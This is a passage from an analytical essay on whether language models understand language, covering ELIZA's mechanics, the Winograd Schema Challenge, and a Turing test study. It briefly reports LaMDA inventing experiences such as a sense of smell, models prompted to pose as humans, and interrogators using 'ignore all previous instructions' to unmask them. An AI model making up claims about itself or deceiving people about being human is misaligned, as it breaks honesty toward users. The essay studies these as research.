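But this is what the sceptic doubts, so a believer who puts it into the definition begs the question in the other direction. The three checks miss this mistake because they test for conditions that are unfairly hard for machines to meet, and this condition may be too easy. To catch it, we have to ask whether something could give all the right answers and still not understand. If the definition rules that out, no discovery about how a machine works could count as evidence that the machine doesn't understand.

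Ordinary cases don't support the definition as strongly as they seem to. In people, good answers usually come with experience, a body and years of learning. Where good performance occurs without the rest, as when Jones relayed moves between two grandmasters, people don't count the performance as understanding.

A believer in machine understanding can avoid circularity by arguing for his standard. Levesque did so when he used his example of the man adding twenty numbers to argue that some behaviour is too complex to produce without the appropriate mental qualities. This is a real claim about how answers are produced because it could turn out to be false, unlike a stipulation that good answers *are* understanding.

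### Summaries and hidden causes

People can agree on a fair definition of understanding and still disagree about what sort of thing the word names. The psychologists MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) worried that their colleagues used the same vocabulary for two kinds of concept, one that only summarises observations and one that posits something unobserved to explain them. They proposed calling the first an *intervening variable* and the second a *hypothetical construct*.

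Electrical resistance is a concept that summarises measurements. To say that a wire has a certain resistance is to say that a given voltage will produce a given current. Physicists suppose the electron, however, to be an entity. Measurements support their claims about electrons, but those claims go beyond the measurements.

Their main example from psychology was *habit strength*, which Clark Hull used in his theory of learning. Hull calculated it roughly like this:

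habit strength = M(1 − e^(−kw)) × e^(−jt) × e^(−ut′) × (1 − e^(−iN))

Here N is the number of times an animal has received a reward for a response, w is the amount of the reward, t is the delay before it arrives, and t′ is the time between the signal and the response. The letter e is the base of natural logarithms, and the other letters are constants. Habit strength rises with the number and size of the rewards and falls as the delays get longer.

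If habit strength is only a name for the right-hand side of the equation, asking whether it really exists just means asking whether the equation fits the animals' behaviour. MacCorquodale and Meehl pointed out that we could multiply out some of the brackets and name other groups of terms, which would give 15 equivalent sets of quantities. No experiment could show that one set was real and another wasn't. But if habit strength is also some state of the animal's nervous system, the claim that it exists has what they called "surplus meaning", a phrase they took from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. The claim could then be false even if the equation fitted perfectly.

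They had no objection to surplus meaning as such. Physicists can derive the law that a gas's pressure times its volume is constant at a fixed temperature (PV = K) from the hypothesis that a gas consists of tiny particles that obey the laws of mechanics, along with a few simplifying assumptions. They can't derive the particle hypothesis from the law. A psychologist who refused to posit anything unobserved would be stricter than physicists are.

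MacCorquodale and Meehl objected to positing things without admitting it. Their example was libido. A writer introduces the word harmlessly, as a general term for sexual needs or basic strivings. A few chapters later, the writer describes libido as flowing, being dammed up and returning to earlier channels, and uses these properties to explain people's symptoms. The word now refers to a fluid, though the writer never said that its meaning would change, and the nervous system has nothing for such a fluid to flow through. MacCorquodale and Meehl asked theorists to state openly what they were supposing to exist, and to make sure that it was compatible with what was known in neighbouring sciences such as physiology.

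It also helps a great deal if we can use the posited cause to predict something other than the facts it was meant to explain. A doctor who says that an infection caused a child's fever and rash can predict that the child's brother may fall ill next, and that a blood test will find signs of the infection. If she said only that the child had "a feverish tendency", she would just be renaming the fever.

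A sceptic's idea of "real understanding" can develop in the same way as the concept of libido. She first uses "understanding" for what people do when they explain, correct and apply ideas. When a model does these things, she says that it lacks the understanding *behind* them, taking for granted that there is something behind them. If the word only summarises what an understander does and would do, her complaint makes no sense, just as it makes no sense to measure a wire's resistance and then ask whether the wire *really* resists. Her complaint does make sense, and may be true, if the word names a cause, but then she has to say what the cause is.

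Some sceptics can say what would be different if a model understood. One might say that a model has memorised sentences about spoons but has no representation of how heat moves. She can then predict that it will answer a question about a sauna incorrectly, and that researchers who examine its workings will find nothing that keeps track of temperature. Even if both predictions fail, she hasn't reified understanding, only made a mistake about the model that she can discover. A sceptic who says only that a spark is missing, and can't say what would be different if it were there, can be accused of reification.

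Our own experience doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because nobody posits their own pain to explain their groaning. But Reichenbach counted other people's minds among "inferred things", along with molecules, so a sceptic needs grounds for crediting her friends with experience as well as for denying it to a machine.

### Scores and wishful names

People who believe machines understand language can also reify understanding, and test scores make this easy to do. In 2018 researchers released a set of language tasks called GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, and a harder version followed in 2019. By June 2023 the best model scored 91.3 on the harder version, above the human estimate of 89.8. *On General Language Understanding* (Schlangen, 2023) says this could mean either that machines had achieved general language understanding or that the tasks had failed to capture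 all that it involves. It reports that most researchers had settled on the second explanation.

Someone might say that a model scored 91.3 *because* it understands language. If "understands" is only a name for scoring well, this explains nothing, like saying that a wire resists a current because of its resistance. If it names something in the model that produced the score, it is a hypothetical construct, and we should expect the model to succeed well beyond the test. A person who understands English can also follow a joke, notice that a friend has misheard, and carry out an oddly worded instruction. Anyone who claims that the model understands language has to check whether it can do comparable things, because the score alone doesn't show that.

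Psychologists have long had this problem with tests for people. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) said that researchers must investigate what a test measures whenever no outside standard or list of contents is accepted as fully defining the quality being tested. Understanding is such a quality. Schlangen similarly wants people who test language models to say what they take understanding to be, since somebody who doesn't know what a test is supposed to measure can't tell whether it has succeeded.

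A high score on an "understanding evaluation" sounds like a high degree of understanding, but researchers chose the name before any model took the test, so the name is not evidence that the test measures understanding. Drew McDermott criticized such names in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), calling them *wishful mnemonics*. As *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes him, a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and is likely to mislead himself more than anyone. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" instead, to see whether the researcher could still convince anybody that it performed some part of understanding.

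Moore thought that saying the language models of 2022 understood was another wishful mnemonic, though he allowed that they understood parts of language. McDermott's advice applies to both sides. It removes a bad reason for believing that a program understands, but the program may still understand. Sceptics use labels too, such as "autocomplete" and "parrot". A sceptic could call the model's workings G0034 and see whether she could still convince anybody that they did *not* amount to understanding.

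In a blog post of May 2026, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman warns against both kinds of carelessness. When a model was asked to explain its reasoning, researchers called the text it produced "reasoning", and she sees no good reason for this except that they wished they could see reasoning. But she also finds it unscientific to declare that only humans can have beliefs. She thinks any line between systems that truly have beliefs and systems that we find it convenient to treat as if they did is arbitrary. Nobody directly observes even a person's "real" beliefs, so researchers who study decisions usually rely on the probabilities that people report when asked, which turns belief into a summary.

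Her suggested remedies include the labels "so-called reasoning" and "fake reasoning". The first is sensible, because it leaves the question open. "Fake" does what she warns against, because it implies the model's reasoning falls on the wrong side of a line she says nobody can draw without being arbitrary.

Hullman's post also gives a way to tell when the word "belief" is more than a summary of what somebody says. As she describes his view, the philosopher Keith Frankish thinks that what people do confirms what they say in a way that has no equivalent for language models. A man who says that the ice is too thin also stays off it, keeps his dog on the lead and warns the children away. His belief explains all of this behavior, so we could have predicted some of it from the rest. If a system only produces text, we have much less to check. A machine that also acted would provide more evidence,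 so this gives no reason to exclude machines permanently.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Believers in machine understanding often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. A sceptic names a task they say requires understanding, a machine does it, and the sceptic then decides that it didn't require understanding. One of the clearest cases is a test that Levesque proposed in 2010 and developed with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. They wanted something more objective than Turing's test, which depends on a human judge. ELIZA had convinced people that it understood them even when they knew it was a machine (Quanta Magazine, 2021).

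The Winograd Schema Challenge is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained a pair of sentences about councilmen who refused some demonstrators a permit. "They" refers to the councilmen when the reason is "they feared violence", and to the demonstrators when it is "they advocated violence". Only one word differs, but a reader seems to need some knowledge of councils and demonstrations to see why it matters. In the best-known pair, a trophy doesn't fit in a brown suitcase because it is too large, or because it is too small. Examiners pick one sentence from each pair at random and ask what the pronoun refers to.

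The pairs make it hard for a program to succeed without understanding the sentences. A program that always chooses the noun nearest to the pronoun, for example, gives the same answer for both sentences and so is right exactly half the time. The designers also barred pairs that a program could solve by simple associations. This excluded "The women stopped taking the pills because they were carcinogenic", since women can't be carcinogenic. It also excluded a sentence about a racing car and a school bus in which one of them "was going so fast", because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. These rules made the pairs hard to write, and Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour.

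For years the test looked hard. The only contest took place in 2016, and the best of six programs got 58% on a preliminary set of 60 pronoun problems. NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge* records that nobody won a prize and the second round never happened. The first system to do better than chance on the original sentences came in 2018 and got 57.1%, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). Researchers then began using large language models further trained on similar problems. Accuracy on a standard set of 273 sentences reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November, compared with around 95% for people.

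In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), Levesque's two collaborators and their co-authors concluded that the test had turned out to be a poor measure of commonsense reasoning, not that machines now had common sense. A believer in machine understanding could reasonably ask whether the two would have faulted the test if machines had kept failing it.

The doubts are more credible because some people had them before the machines passed. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Two months later Ed Hovy predicted that a smart graduate student with the right resources would solve it. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance. In 2013 Charles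 Ortiz and others suggested that programs should also have to explain their choices. But these warnings defend only the people who gave them, because the designers heard them and went ahead.

In *On Our Best Behaviour*, Levesque (2014) distinguished intelligent behaviour from a good semblance of it that a program achieves with "cheap tricks". He was writing when machines were still failing the Winograd Schema Challenge, so he can't have invented the distinction to explain away their success. However, he had designed the challenge to expose such tricks, and still had to show that the systems that later succeeded were using them.

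Some of the evidence that they were is weaker than it looks. Other researchers found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by simple word patterns. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. "It" is probably the roof, because people repair roofs much more often than trees. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed the other 236 would score only about 57%. To reach 90%, it would have to get about 209 of those 236 right.

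The 273 sentences had also been on the web for years, so the models might have seen them in training, but that can't be the whole explanation either. GLUE included a version of the challenge with previously unpublished test sentences, and a system scored 89.0% on it in June 2019. That system must have learned something about pronouns that applied to sentences it hadn't seen.

Better evidence came from experiments by Yanai Elazar and his colleagues, which Kocijan and colleagues describe. Elazar's team changed the form of the task, the training and the scoring to correct for flaws they had found, and the accuracy of existing models dropped significantly. Models that picked the right noun also often failed to pick the right explanation for it. If a system chose the trophy because it knew how objects fit into containers, we would expect it to recognise that reason in a list.

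Kocijan and colleagues concluded that it had been a mistake to think that resolving pronouns requires common sense. The machines' success alone doesn't establish this, because it could equally mean that the machines had acquired the common sense needed for these sentences. Choosing between the two conclusions depends on what else the machines could do. The designers had assumed that success would come from commonsense knowledge, which would also show up in many other tasks. In the systems of 2019 it mostly didn't, so giving up the assumption was a correction. They also admitted that the mistake was theirs and that their arguments for the test had not been solid enough.

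The correction applies only to the systems they had evidence about, so it doesn't justify dismissing a later model that can explain its choices and use the same knowledge elsewhere. Kocijan and colleagues come closer to evasion when they say of systems such as ChatGPT that their abilities, "even if consistent", don't prove that they are intelligent agents. That is true if they mean logical proof, but by that standard nobody's abilities prove that they are intelligent. If they mean that consistent abilities wouldn't even be good evidence, they need to say what would be.

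They do give part of one. They doubt that any set of small, similar questions can test common sense, and suggest asking a machine to read a long document and answer questions about it in its own words, or to carry out a new task from verbal instructions. An examiner could also question the machine interactively. Anyone who accepts these tests in advance has to take a pass seriously or find an independent fault in the test, as Elazar did with the Winograd Schema Challenge. But free answers are much harder to mark than a choice between a trophy and a suitcase, so these tests need the human judge that Levesque and his colleagues wanted to avoid.

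## How ELIZA worked, and whether language models are more of the same

Levesque and his colleagues distrusted human judges partly because ELIZA had won people over with such simple methods. Some sceptics now cite ELIZA to warn that people are easy to fool, and others to claim that language models work the same way it did. To assess the second claim, we have to look at how ELIZA produced its replies.

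### Tracing a reply

ELIZA ran on a shared computer at MIT, and people talked to it through a typewriter. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes the program's rules in enough detail for a reader to work out some replies by hand. Suppose somebody types, "It seems that you hate me."

The program reads the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords. The largest dictionary that Weizenbaum had tried contained about fifty, so most words in most sentences are not in it. "You" is a keyword, and it comes with a list of templates, which Weizenbaum called decomposition rules. One of them is

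(0 YOU 0 ME)

where each 0 stands for any number of words. The sentence fits this template, which cuts it into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The template has a reassembly rule attached:

(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

The program replaces the 3 with the third part and types, "What makes you think I hate you". (The full program changes "you" to "I" and "me" to "you" before it tries any template, so its rule looks for "I" followed by "you". The reply is the same.) If the sentence had been "It seems that you hate", the template would not have matched, because there is no "me", and the program would have tried the next template on the list.

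If "hate" is replaced with a made-up verb, as in "It seems that you glorp me", the sentence still fits the template, and the program outputs "What makes you think I glorp you". The third part could be any string of letters, because the program only copies it. Weizenbaum made the same point with a rule that turns "I am BLAH" into "How long have you been BLAH", "independently of the meaning of BLAH". The rule gives a sympathetic reply to "I am very unhappy these days", but it also turns "I am twenty minutes late" into "How long have you been twenty minutes late".

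Many sentences contain more than one keyword, so Weizenbaum ranked the keywords. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" may be keywords. If the program used "I", it would reply, "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people who say it usually have somebody particular in mind, so the program asks, "Who in particular are you thinking of".

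The program uses the reassembly rules for each template in turn to avoid repeating itself. Somebody who types "Am I sick" may get "Do you believe you are sick" or "Why do you ask", depending on how many earlier sentences matched the same template.

When a sentence contains no keyword, the program can fall back on a stock remark such as "Please go on" or "I see". A more impressive method is to return to something the user said earlier. Whenever "my" is the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, the program uses that sentence to make an extra reply, which it stores for later. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user says early on, "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." Many lines later, after some talk about a father who is afraid of everybody, the user types only "Bullies". The program then gives its stored reply, a question about whether that is connected with what the user said about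 the boyfriend.

A therapist who asked this would have seen a possible connection between the bullies and the boyfriend. ELIZA had found no keyword, so it printed a stored reply. It would have printed the same reply if the user had typed "Bananas" at that point.

Weizenbaum thought the program contained some information about the world. The rule for "everybody" relies on a hypothesis about how people talk, and he called the whole set of rules, in a loose sense, a model of certain aspects of the world. But he had worked out the hypothesis himself, and the program could use it only to produce that one kind of reply.

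### What users made of it

The best-known rules made ELIZA respond roughly like a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to talk by reflecting their own remarks back to them. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can get away with seeming to know almost nothing. If a patient says that she went for a long boat ride and the therapist replies, "Tell me about boats", she will assume he has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that the speaker herself makes this assumption. She credits her listener with knowledge and insight, which protects her feeling that he understands her.

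Weizenbaum reported that some people were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He gave no figures and didn't say what had persuaded them. Users also wanted to be alone with the program, hence the title of IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. In one well-known story, Weizenbaum told his secretary that he had access to all the conversation logs, and she was outraged at the invasion of her privacy.

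The secretary's anger is poor evidence that ELIZA fooled its users, although people tell the story to show how completely it did. A diarist would be just as angry to learn that her employer had been reading her diary, even though she doesn't believe it understands her. People can enjoy confiding in something, and want privacy, without having any opinion about what it understands. The people who insisted that ELIZA was human are better evidence, since they clearly held a false belief.

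Weizenbaum concluded that it was easy to create and maintain an "illusion of understanding". He saw a danger in this because people were beginning to make important decisions based on what computers told them. He also thought the illusion could break. A speaker can explain away an odd reply or two, but eventually the explanations become too complicated or contradict each other, and the speaker may abandon their whole picture of the listener. He suggested making ELIZA worse in controlled steps to find out when people would stop believing in it.

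Weizenbaum's crucial test of understanding was whether a listener could draw valid conclusions from what people told it. Keeping a conversation going wasn't enough. If a man says he isn't married and later mentions his wife, a listener who is following will wonder whether he is widowed, divorced or confused. ELIZA couldn't draw such conclusions because it kept only a few of the sentences that users typed. Sceptics cite Weizenbaum's paper against machine understanding, but in it he was fairly hopeful about later machines. He hoped that a better program would build up a picture of the person it was talking to and show where its knowledge ended, whereas one of ELIZA's main objectives had been to hide its lack of understanding.

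### What a language model does with a sentence

A language model also produces text from text, but it has no templates with blanks in them. Rapaport describes it, to a first approximation, as "super-autocomplete". The model takes all the text so far and gives a probability to each possible next word (or piece of a word). In symbols, it calculates

P(next word | word 1, word 2, …, word *n*)

where the *n* words include what the user typed and what the model has already written, up to some maximum length. The system picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation with *n* + 1 words.

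When ELIZA replies to "It seems that you hate me", it copies the word "hate" into its reply, and the word affects nothing else. In a language model, replacing "hate" with "owe" can change the probability of every word that follows, and so can a remark the user made earlier in the conversation. A model could still make poor use of the words that affect its reply.

Listing these probabilities for every possible text would be as impossible as building Block's machine, so the model has to apply the same stored numbers to texts nobody has written before.

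Some conversations with LaMDA that Agüera y Arcas published in 2022 show the difference. LaMDA was a Google model that few outsiders could try at the time. He told it that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke". LaMDA replied that this was too bad and added, "Did it cut you?" When he asked what had broken, it answered that the bottle had. He then said that he had dropped a violin on a bowling ball and it broke. LaMDA replied that this sounded sad, and that the violin had broken.

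Both sentences have the form "I dropped the X on the Y and it broke". Y broke in the first and X broke in the second, so a rule that always picked the same position would get one of them wrong. LaMDA's answers must have depended on which nouns he used. Its question about being cut also drew on a fact he hadn't mentioned, that broken glass is sharp. ELIZA's "Tell me about boats", by contrast, relies on the user for all the knowledge about boats.

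But a program could pass this test without knowing much about falling objects. It could have learned that "broke" often appears near "bottle" and "violin" and rarely near "bowling ball". The Winograd Schema Challenge barred pairs of sentences that simple associations could solve, and might well have barred this one. The test would be harder to pass this way if the same object broke in one sentence and survived in the other. For example, an egg breaks when a plate falls on it, but the plate breaks when it falls on an anvil. A program could still pass by ranking objects by fragility, though such a ranking is already a small piece of knowledge about the world.

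Other remarks by LaMDA deserve less credit. It said it really liked the island of Crete, had a sense of smell, and loved the desert after rain. Agüera y Arcas admits that it was "bullshitting", since it had no nose and had never been to an island. Its training had rewarded sensible, specific answers and penalised "I don't know". A model trained this way would probably name a favourite island whether or not it had one, so LaMDA's answer is no evidence that it had one.

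The economist Gary Smith got much worse results in 2022 from OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion adjustable numbers. He asked it four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. Two answers were yes, one was no, and one was that it depended, followed by a question about whether he had a TV. One of the "yes" answers included the claim that the spiral stairs would make his descent uncomfortable. When he asked who was President of the United States, the replies included "Lincoln" and "Are you sure you want to know?" Smith thought the program failed in these ways because it literally didn't know what any of the words meant.

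Others objected that GPT-3 was built to continue documents rather than answer questions, and that it chose among likely continuations partly at random. A document that contains the question "Who is the President of the United States?" might well be a comedy sketch. This explains some of the silly answers, but it is less convincing for the question about the stairs. A model that gives substantial probability to both "yes, it is safe" and "no, it is not safe" has at best a weak grasp of the danger.

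Somebody also gave GPT-3 a story that Agüera y Arcas had given LaMDA. Alice leaves her glasses in a drawer, and while she is out of the room Bob hides them under a sofa cushion. When asked where Alice would look first, LaMDA correctly answered the drawer, but GPT-3 answered the cushion. So even in 2022, a finding about one language model didn't necessarily hold for another. Both models are now outdated, and their answers are no guide to what today's models can do.

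They are still useful for the comparison with ELIZA, which could never have been wrong about stairs because it made no claims about them. GPT-3's answer about the spiral stairs was nonsense, but it did make a claim about stairs.

### A Turing test with ELIZA in it

Jones and Bergen (2026) tested ELIZA and several language models with the same game in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released in 2025. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with two witnesses at once, one a person and the other a machine. Both were meant to seem human, and after at most five minutes the interrogator had to say which was the person.

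The players were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. This produced 1,023 games for analysis, with a median length of eight messages.

Jones and Bergen gave the language models written instructions, or *prompts*. In the basic prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and they included some recent news and details of the game. In the *persona* prompt, they also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The percentages below show how often interrogators chose the machine as the human. Guessing alone would give about 50%.

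| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen say that a machine passes if interrogators do no better than chance at picking out the person. By that standard, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed with the persona prompt, and interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the person significantly more often than they chose the real people. With the basic prompt, both models passed among the Prolific workers but failed among the undergraduates.

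ELIZA was there to check that the interrogators were paying attention. If they had all been guessing, every machine would have scored about 50% and appeared to pass. They usually identified ELIZA as a machine, so they must have been able to tell some machines from people.

The interrogators' comments suggest that ELIZA's 23% is a poor measure of the ELIZA effect, in which people think the program understands them. Many judged ELIZA human because it didn't behave as they expected AI to behave. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". Some apparently took it for a human because it was so unhelpful, whereas people in 1966 did so because it seemed to understand them. Others may have been guessing. Even if ELIZA had deceived nobody, it would have scored 23% if 46% of interrogators had tossed a coin and the rest had always been right.

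GPT-4o scored slightly lower than ELIZA, and GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt didn't score significantly higher. The test doesn't measure how much a machine can explain, since either model could have explained why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one, while ELIZA could only have asked why the user wanted to know.

### Objections to the result

In response to the complaint that five minutes is too short, Jones and Bergen ran another study of 396 fifteen-minute games with 205 people from Prolific. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of its games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Both language models had the persona prompt. Tripling the time didn't help people identify the language models, though fifteen minutes may still be too short for an interrogator who doesn't know what to ask.

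The interrogators were also ordinary people with no reward for being right. Experts might do better, though in these studies people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no more accurate than anyone else. Jones and Bergen agree that researchers should test experts, offer prizes, and let interrogators practise.

A more serious objection is that GPT-4.5 passed because of the persona prompt. Interrogators judged it to be the human in 73% of games with the persona, but only 36% without it. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and that people wrote all of ELIZA's. This fairly answers the claim that a model with a prompt hasn't really passed. But the prompt also described how to seem human, which the model apparently couldn't figure out for itself. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that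 the models may be better at appearing human than at working out what this would take.

The persona prompt mostly changed the model's manner, so perhaps the models passed by using superficial tricks such as slang. Jones and Bergen accept that style mattered but deny that tricks alone could be enough, because a machine had to seem more human than a real person in half of its games. This reply is weaker than it looks, because two witnesses who chat about their weekends for five minutes don't have to show much understanding, and the one with the more natural slang may win. Unlike the model, the human witnesses had not been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old, and Jones and Bergen allow that people might have equalled the model with the same instructions.

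The interrogators' methods support this doubt. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style. One of the more reliable reasons for judging a witness human was that the witness didn't know something the interrogator expected a machine to know. A test in which ignorance is a sign of being human can't be a good test of understanding. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how human a witness seems, not intelligence directly.

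### Friendly conversation and aggressive probing

Interrogators could have asked harder questions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett contrasted "friendly conversation" with "aggressive probing", and Rapaport uses these names for different kinds of Turing test. In Rapaport's friendly test, the judge is an ordinary person who has a simple conversation with the system and can't tell it from a human, or doesn't care to. In his probing test, the judge is an AI expert who runs a sophisticated experiment and can tell the difference.

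Rapaport describes the judges partly by their verdicts, with a friendly judge always passing the system and a probing judge always failing it. Distinguishing them by how they ask questions is more useful. A friendly judge interprets each reply charitably and moves on. A probing judge chooses questions that a system without understanding would probably get wrong, and must be willing to pass a system that answers them correctly.

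ELIZA does quite well with a friendly judge but fails when someone probes it. Suppose a woman tells it that her brother has sold his boat to her uncle, and then asks who owns the boat now. ELIZA has no way to work out the answer. At best, it might later remark that she had mentioned her brother. A question like this is a better test of what ELIZA understands than a long, sympathetic conversation.

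The interrogators in Jones and Bergen's study fell somewhere in between. They knew that one of the two witnesses was a machine, so they had reason to be suspicious, but most of them still chatted. Their most accurate methods were to type something bizarre or to give an order like "ignore all previous instructions", in the hope that a language model would obey it. These methods are aggressive, but they test whether the witness is a machine rather than whether it understands. Obeying the order doesn't show that a model doesn't understand heat or boats, any more than a foreign accent shows that a doctor doesn't understand medicine.

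### ELIZA as a warning about observers

ELIZA's reception is a good reason to distrust the impression that a machine understands. Suppose 90% of people feel understood when they talk to somebody who understands them, and 60% feel understood by a program that doesn't. Learning that a user felt understood should then multiply the odds that the system understands by only 90/60, or 1.5. If the odds were one to nine before, they would now be one to six. These figures are invented, but the impression is weak evidence whenever the two percentages are close.

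If a million users have the impression that a program understands them, their agreement adds little evidence that it does. If they all tend to read a mind into text, that tendency explains all their reports.

Rapaport describes a conversation with ELIZA in which the user pretended to be Hamlet. The program's replies were mostly repetitions and canned remarks, but towards the end it repeated an earlier comment at just the right moment, and the user exclaimed, "How interesting! I never thought of that!" The user had gained a new idea about the play, but it came from their own knowledge of *Hamlet*, and the program had only happened to put two sentences together.

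This example suggests that we can decide how far the warning extends by asking who supplied the content. When ELIZA says "Tell me about boats", or a horoscope says that a reader is facing a difficult choice, the person supplies nearly all the meaning. If a model explains that metal carries heat away from the hand, the explanation is in the text. A physicist can mark it right or wrong without feeling understood or knowing whether a student or a machine wrote it. The ELIZA effect is therefore no reason to doubt her marks, though she may still wonder whether the writer had memorised the answer.

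Observers can also make the opposite mistake and deny understanding that is there. Rapaport mentions the term *anthropectomy* for wrongly denying a human quality to an animal, and he thinks the idea applies equally to AI systems. In Jones and Bergen's study, each time an interrogator judged the machine to be the human, they also judged a real person to be a machine. Those real people understood the conversation but failed to give that impression. If impressions are a poor reason to believe that something understands, they are also a poor reason to deny it.

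A sceptic who wants to go further than a warning about observers has to say something about the models themselves.

### Whether a language model is a bigger ELIZA

The usual next step is to say that language models are "just" matching patterns, as ELIZA did, with many more patterns. The case for this is better than its critics sometimes admit:

1. ELIZA turned strings of words into other strings by means of patterns in their form.
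2. A language model does the same, with vastly more patterns.
3. More patterns would have made ELIZA more convincing, but they wouldn't have made it understand anything.
4. So language models are more convincing than ELIZA without understanding any more than it did.

Several considerations support the second premise. A model trained only on text can find patterns only in text, and it calculates the probabilities of words, not of events. Its training can also reward it for sounding right where it has nothing to be right about, as LaMDA's did with the islands. As with ELIZA, its replies would mean something to a reader even if they meant nothing to the machine. Weizenbaum compared ELIZA to a translating program, which can turn meaningful sentences into other meaningful sentences while "it operates only syntactically", that is, on their form alone.

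The third premise is true of ELIZA because, as Weizenbaum explained, the limits on extending its "understanding" came from the program, not from its list of keywords and templates. Even with fifty million keywords, it would have discarded nearly everything people told it, so it couldn't have drawn conclusions from what they said.

But this explanation doesn't apply to language models, which calculate each word from all of the preceding text. The step from the third premise to the conclusion wrongly assumes that they share the limit that would make even a larger ELIZA fail. Language models may have other limits that are just as bad, but a sceptic would have to identify them.

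The second premise has a different problem, which is that "pattern" can be read narrowly or broadly. In the narrow sense, a pattern is a template with blanks, like the one that turned "glorp" into a question. Language models don't work by filling in such templates. In the broad sense, a pattern is any regularity. The fact that a falling object covers four times the distance in twice the time is a pattern, and someone who has grasped it understands something about falling. A sceptic who says that a model only matches patterns in the broad sense therefore hasn't yet given a reason to doubt that it understands.

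"It only predicts the next word" has the same weakness, because it describes the model's task but not how the model does it. Suppose three people each see a table of high tides at a harbour and have to predict the next entry. One remembers the table from a book. Another notices that the times get later by about fifty minutes a day and adds fifty minutes to the last one. The third works it out from the positions of the moon and the sun. All three only predict the next entry, but they don't understand the tides equally well.

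Rapaport compares models with people. Someone could say that human thought is nothing but neurons firing, just as a model's output is nothing but statistical prediction, yet few of us would conclude that human thought isn't worth studying in its own right. The comparison shows that calling something "nothing but" its low-level workings proves very little. But it doesn't show that a model has anything like thought at a higher level, since a pocket calculator can also be described as nothing but transistors switching, and it doesn't think.

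Rapaport then argues that a judge who sees only the output can ignore how the machine produced it, and he calls the talk of parrots a red herring. This is reasonable if the question is how people do or should respond to a machine in conversation. It is less helpful for deciding whether the machine understands, since Block's lookup table also gives sensible replies.

A sceptic may answer that language models and ELIZA are alike in a deeper way, because neither has ever touched a boat or felt anything. This may be a serious objection to language models, but the comparison with ELIZA doesn't strengthen it. Someone who thinks that understanding requires contact with the world, or consciousness, will deny that a text-only model understands, however much its workings differ from ELIZA's. The comparison is persuasive because everybody already agrees that ELIZA didn't understand. But most people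 agree because they can see how ELIZA worked, and this reason doesn't automatically apply to a machine that works in another way.

The comparison with ELIZA is stronger as a claim about particular models and particular questions. Some of a model's answers may depend on shallow associations, such as the one between "broke" and "bottle", while others depend on something closer to a grasp of the subject. GPT-3's answers about the stairs seem to depend on shallow associations. Finding out how common such answers are in another model requires changing the nouns in the questions, asking follow-up questions, or examining the model's workings.

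Weizenbaum began his paper by remarking that "to explain is to explain away". Once people see how a program works, he wrote, they think "I could have written that" and stop calling it intelligent. This reaction isn't always justified, because a full explanation of how somebody understands tides wouldn't show that she doesn't understand them. It was justified with ELIZA because the explanation showed that what the user said hardly mattered. Nobody can yet explain a language model's replies as completely. Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's rules himself, but training sets the billions of numbers in a language model. Researchers have to discover afterwards what those numbers do, so calling the model a bigger ELIZA is a prediction about what they will find.

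## A behavioural criterion that can be defended

Until researchers can explain a language model's workings as completely as Weizenbaum explained ELIZA's, much of the evidence about what the model understands will have to come from its answers. Anyone who relies on that evidence needs a behavioural criterion, a standard for judging understanding by what a system does or would do. ELIZA must fail this criterion, and passing it must give an undecided person some reason to think the system understands.

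### Understanding as good answers

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) propose an unusually exact criterion in *Understanding Understanding*. They call the subject to be understood, such as arithmetic or magnetism, the *scope*, and define it by a set of questions and the probability that an examiner will ask each one. The set has to be explicit because "understanding arithmetic" means something different for a fifteen-year-old than for a prize-winning mathematician. It should also include natural rewordings of each question, so that nobody can pass by memorising one wording.

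Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, and an answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous". A system understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

- average score over the whole scope ≥ PG
- probability of a ridiculous answer ≤ RID

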